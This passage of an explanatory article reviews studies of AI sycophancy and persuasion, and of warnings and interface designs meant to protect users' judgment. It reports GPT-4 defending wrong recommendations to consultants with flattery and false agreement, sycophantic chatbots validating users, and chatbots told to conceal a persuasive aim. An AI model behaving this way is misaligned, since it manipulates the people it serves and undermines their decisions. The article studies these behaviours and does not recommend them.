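These consultants were doing familiar work, and their results could affect their bonuses. Yet those with GPT-4 were right less often than those without it, and the group that had also received guidance on prompting did worst. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the guidance helped. It may have encouraged people to hand over more of the work to GPT-4.

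The graders, who did not know the right answer, also found the arguments of consultants with GPT-4 more coherent, even when those consultants recommended the wrong brand. A senior partner who judged these recommendations by how well they read would therefore have had less warning of a mistake.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might solve this task easily. The researchers picked a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the loss of accuracy is not an estimate for consulting work in general. But the consultants also had trouble recognising which tasks the model did badly, and that could still apply.

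The experiment provides less evidence about differences in skill. On the shoe tasks, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on a preliminary task gained more from GPT-4 than those in the top half. Some of that difference may be luck, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. On the brand task, consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right. That figure averages all three groups, so it doesn't show whether experience helped anyone resist GPT-4's mistakes.

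### What happened when consultants pushed back

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and their co-authors studied the conversations of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers while choosing a clothing brand for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the model usually defended its recommendation, and did so more forcefully the more they challenged it. At first it added statistics and analysis that supported its original answer. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to logic, its credibility and its rapport with the user.

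Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants. The same number had access to GPT-4 for the brand task in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, so the 72 are probably those who tried to check its answers. If so, about 70% never tried to.

Downes (2026) objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the business case had a single correct answer. He also points out that a model asked to validate its answer will try to support it. This is a fair criticism of the word "manipulating", but it doesn't make the replies a better check on the answer. A more serious limitation is that every consultant used the same model. Without a comparison group using a less insistent model, we can't tell from the conversations how much the persuasion changed the consultants' final recommendations.

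Defending an answer in this way is almost the opposite of giving way to the user. If the manager tells her assistant that its cost estimate looks too low, a sycophantic assistant raises the estimate. GPT-4 in these conversations changed its demeanour but not its stance, telling consultants things like "You are correct in your assessment" while still recommending the same brand. Whether the model gives way may depend on how the user objects. "I get 112" gives it another answer to accept, while "Can you justify that?" mostly invites more justification.

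Both responses make an assistant's reaction to a challenge uninformative. What the manager can learn from it depends on a ratio:

odds the answer is right, if the assistant stands by it = odds before × (chance it stands by a right answer ÷ chance it stands by a wrong one)

Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the estimate is right. If the assistant stands by 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its standing firm should raise her belief to about 88%, and its backing down should lower it to 25%. If it defends 95% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and she should still believe 70%. The same is true of an assistant that drops 90% of its answers under any pressure. (These percentages are invented.)

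Experts are no better than novices at reading a signal that contains no information. Their expertise helps them evaluate the reasons an assistant gives, but an assistant defending a conclusion gives reasons for only one side. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also notes that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm consultants into overriding their own judgment.

### Law students and small businesses

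The evidence from law concerns students more than practising lawyers. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors describe a study by Choi and Schwarcz in which AI greatly helped the weakest students on law school exams, while the strongest students did worse with it. The strongest students may have replaced their own good answers with the model's more ordinary ones.

In the same review of earlier work, a study by Otis and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Among small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya, high performers benefited from AI advice, while low performers tended to do worse when they followed it. This may be because students taking an exam are given the problem, whereas entrepreneurs have to decide which of many plausible suggestions suit their business. If so, skill would matter most for choosing among an assistant's ideas, but neither study tested this.

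### An expert opinion to echo

Researchers know least about whether expertise makes sycophancy worse. Many of the clinical experiments can't test this because the AI's advice was fixed before the physician gave an opinion. In ordinary use, a physician may first tell the assistant which disease she suspects.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* offers indirect evidence. It tested six models on 1,273 medical exam questions turned into conversations with simulated patients. The conversational format alone changed the models' accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but all six became markedly less accurate when the patients' messages reflected biased beliefs. A physician's mistaken suspicion might mislead a model in the same way, and perhaps more, because she can support it with technical detail. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same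 wrong opinion from a specialist and from a layperson and comparing how often it agrees.

An assistant that echoes its user does less harm on average when the user is an expert, because experts are right more often. Suppose a specialist is right in 90 of 100 cases and a novice in 60. An adviser who was right 90% of the time, and whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would catch 9 of the specialist's 10 mistakes and 36 of the novice's 40. An assistant that always agreed would catch none, so the novice would lose four times as many corrections. But colleagues are less likely to question a specialist, so a larger share of her mistakes may go unnoticed. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot did great damage by confirming students' mistaken theories. Nobody has run a comparable test with professional programmers.

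An assistant could also change what an expert pays attention to without persuading her of anything false. Requarth gives the example of a neuroscientist who asks an AI for comments on a grant proposal. She can recognise a scientific error in a comment, but may not notice that the comments have changed which problems she considers important. Requarth knows of no study that has tracked whether this happens to scientists who use AI in their own field.

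## Which warnings and designs protect judgment?

Expertise protects people only partly, so they may also need warnings about the assistant or a different way of working with it. But a measure that makes an assistant's replies less sycophantic, or makes users more suspicious of them, may not improve users' judgments.

### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no warning, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner only identified the chatbot as an AI. Another warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest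 added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows the difference each banner made compared with no banner, as Cohen's d.

| Rating | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
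| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Being in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

None of the effects in the last two rows is statistically significant. The warnings made people think a little less of the chatbot, but did not reliably make them doubt their own conduct or feel more willing to apologise.

The gap between perception and influence may be smaller than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09, although only the first result is significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. Their data rule out a benefit of 0.15 or more from this warning on willingness to make amends, but not on people's sense of being in the right, where the 95% range extends to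 0.20.

A study by Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, similarly found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Warning people about slanted autocomplete suggestions also did not reduce the suggestions' effect on their opinions.

### Why might a warning lower trust but not influence?

One proposed explanation is that people use a warning when they deliberately evaluate the chatbot, whereas flattery works by making them feel understood. This fits with the finding that the banners did not significantly reduce that feeling, and with the older experiment in which a department store's leaflet influenced people who had seen through its compliments. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that it is happening to them. Or a warning may make people feel they understand the system, which earlier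 research suggests can make them rely on it more. The experiment tested none of these explanations directly.

The chatbot may also have had little influence on people's views, leaving the warning little to undo. Everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, and the researchers measured views of the dispute only afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot had changed them. A woman who starts the chat convinced that her sister was to blame will still blame her sister if she ignores everything the chatbot says. At best, a warning can undo whatever the chatbot added to her conviction, but it doesn't give her the sister's side of the story.

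### Warnings against persuasion work better

Warnings have worked better when a chatbot is trying to change people's minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and was told to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

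The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure led people to find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and to favour stronger penalties for it.

A general warning can also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They warned some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. They estimate that the warnings reduced a chatbot's effect on political attitudes by 48% (95% range 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection.

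The 48% figure averages the percentage reductions across topics. In points, people without a warning moved by about 8.4 on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced that by about 2 on average, which is closer to a quarter. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. The experiments don't show whether people became better at rejecting misleading arguments or just harder to persuade, which would also make them less likely to accept a correction.

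These results may differ from those on flattery because the persuasive chatbots moved people further, so the warnings had more to undo. People may also find it easier to argue with a chatbot that opposes their views than with one that flatters them, because arguing with a flattering chatbot means arguing against their own views. In the UK experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing.

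Warnings about factual mistakes have a weaker record. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, people who read descriptions of where an AI tends to fail got better at catching its errors on three kinds of task. People can learn where to look for errors from a specific warning, but not from a general one. If the manager reads that her assistant often gets totals wrong in long tables, she knows to add up the column.

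### What the law requires

Lawmakers have most often required the plain AI label, which had no detectable effect in these experiments. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. California's Senate Bill 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human.

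Newer state laws regulate the chatbot's behaviour. New York's Senate Bill S9051B is mainly a ban, although Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite it, along with the California law, as an example of the interest in warning labels. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that it prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots' interactions with under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. The state attorney general can sue developers who break the law. Companies will also have to check users' ages and offer at least one method that doesn't rely on a government ID, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

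California added its own rules in September 2026. According to Levy, developers must undergo an outside audit, evaluate how their chatbots could harm children and explain what they have done to remove those dangers.

The evidence somewhat supports regulating what chatbots say instead of adding a label, although these experiments tested adults and New York's law protects children. Flattery is also hard to define in law, partly because a chatbot that calls a child's essay excellent may be right. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

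### Asking instead of telling

Users can reduce sycophancy by rephrasing their requests. *Ask don't tell*, a paper by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how phrasing affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each one into ten statements. The statements varied in how certain the user sounded, whether the user spoke in the first person, and whether the claim was positive or negative. Two AI graders scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

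Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher on average, according to AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, the institute's summary. Sycophancy also increased with the user's apparent certainty. The manager could express the same thought in four ways, from most to least likely to produce a sycophantic reply:

- I am convinced that we should move all the customer records at once.
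- I believe that we should move all the customer records at once.
- We should move all the customer records at once.
- Should we move all the customer records at once?

Developers can automate the rewording. In one version, a separate model turned the user's statement into a question and passed it to the model that answered. In the other, a single model was told to rephrase the statement as a question before answering. Both reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and using two models worked best. One likely reason is that the answering model then receives only the question, without the user's conviction, while a model told not to flatter still receives a prompt that shows what the user wants to hear.

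More detailed instructions can also help. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first assistant to judge claims on their merits, point out flaws in the user's reasoning, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Under pressure, it was considerably more accurate than the same model without those instructions. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't show whether detailed instructions work better than rewording.

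The institute measured only the models' replies, so its experiment doesn't show that rewording helps people judge better. The prompts were also artificial single messages on matters without a clear correct answer. Rewording may help less with an assistant that remembers the user's preferences from earlier conversations, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile increased inappropriate agreement.

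Naveed and Fain tested people, who discussed policy with either an accuracy-first assistant or the default version. Those who used the accuracy-first assistant were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions, but not significantly more likely to change them. The questions had no correct answers, so it's unclear whether the loss of confidence was an improvement. People also found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying. Rewording a message takes a user almost no effort, but the automatic version, which uses two models, needs an extra step for each message. It could also seem cold if it removed the feelings from a message about a bereavement.

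### Making people think about the advice

Other designs keep the AI's conclusion the same but change how people receive it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people in the US two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

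Some people saw GPT-4o's advice unchanged. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with red highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence, or without its final answer, so they had to work out the conclusion from the reasoning. The table shows how people responded on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
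|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and removing the answer both significantly increased the rejection of bad advice. People also followed good advice less often with these designs, although those differences could be chance. To measure whether people could tell the two apart, the researchers used a ratio:

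appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

People followed good advice 1.17 times as often as bad advice when the advice was unchanged (0.66 ÷ 0.56), and 1.62 times as often with the reminder. The reminder was the only design that raised this ratio significantly (p = 0.04).

A design that makes people more cautious can do harm when the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI's advice was good in nine out of ten disagreements, and people reacted as they did in the table. They would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's about 64% of the time with unchanged advice, 70% with the reminder, 59% with the final answer removed, and 53% with highlighting.

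The reminder's success could easily be due to chance, since it was one of twelve comparisons of the ratio and had a p-value of 0.04. No design significantly improved the ratio when people estimated the contents of the jars, and none significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. Bo, Wan and Anderson also warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every reply.

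The reminder took hardly any extra time. Removing the final answer nearly doubled the time people spent on advice about the jars, relative to the time they spent on their own estimates. People found the advice less helpful with all three designs, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions overall, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the AI than after they made the right choice.

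### Answering before seeing the advice

Everyone in that experiment committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which the researchers describe as a form of cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying it. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

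Everyone in the LSAT experiment answered first, so it can't show how much answering first helped. Much of the research on reliance has the same problem. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers and found that 20 used a sequential procedure, in which people typically answer before they see the advice. Over-reliance may be more common in ordinary use than in these studies, because many people ask the AI before thinking about the question. The review also gives little reason to expect other interventions to work reliably. They improved appropriate reliance in seven papers, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

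Answering first may matter less for professionals who would form their own view anyway, since AI helped the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial whether its opinion came before or after theirs. Answering first also takes time, and it can keep people from using better advice because they tend to stay close to their first answers.

Having users answer a question before they ask the assistant helps against sycophancy only if the assistant doesn't see their answer. For example, a manager can write her estimate in a notebook before she asks how long a database move is likely to take, so that the assistant can't echo it.

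### Assistants that ask questions or give other views

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that assistants could present several perspectives, or interview users about their situation before taking a side. They hope this would reduce the harm from sycophancy without making assistants less appealing, but they did not test the designs. The suggestion makes sense because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies are less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

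The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes close to testing the first idea. They instructed a neutral AI to present multiple perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and confirmed that its replies differed from those of the sycophantic AI as intended. But the neutral AI did not leave people significantly less certain of their views than the sycophantic AI did.

Only the challenging AI, which offered counterarguments, lowered people's certainty. Lower certainty is an improvement only if people were too certain to begin with, and personal problems have no known correct answers to check this against. Most people preferred the sycophantic version when they could compare all three, so it may also be optimistic to hope that an assistant can challenge people and keep its appeal.

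Less evidence supports assistants that mainly ask questions. The number of questions made no detectable difference in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, but those questions came up in ordinary conversation and weren't designed to expose weak reasoning. A question that does so, such as "What would your colleagues say against this plan?", could help the manager more than "Would you like a timeline?"

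### Judging work without knowing who made it

A more direct remedy for authorship bias is to hide the author from the people who judge the work. Researchers have mostly used blind evaluation to measure the bias, but their experiments also indicate how it could reduce it. In Haverals and Martin's comparison of writing styles, true labels removed people's slight preference for GPT-4's passages, so hiding the authors would have changed which writer won. Labels influenced AI judges more than people, so an organisation that grades work with a language model has even more reason to remove names and statements about AI use first.

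Evaluators can hide other details besides who wrote a text. When Naveed and Fain had a model grade people's emails, they also hid whether each email was a first draft or the final version, so the scores couldn't reflect an assumption that revision improves a text.

Hiding the author's name does not remove halo effects, because a polished argument for a wrong answer reads just as well without a name on it. Readers may also guess the author, rightly or wrongly, and in a small team they may recognise whose work it is.

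Blinding can also hide something the reader should know, such as whether a person checked the figures in a budget. The manager could have her colleagues score the plan's clarity and reasoning first, then tell them how she used AI and let them decide which figures to verify. This takes a little longer than an ordinary review, but she doesn't have to conceal anything. If they then want to lower their clarity scores, they will have to find a reason in the text.
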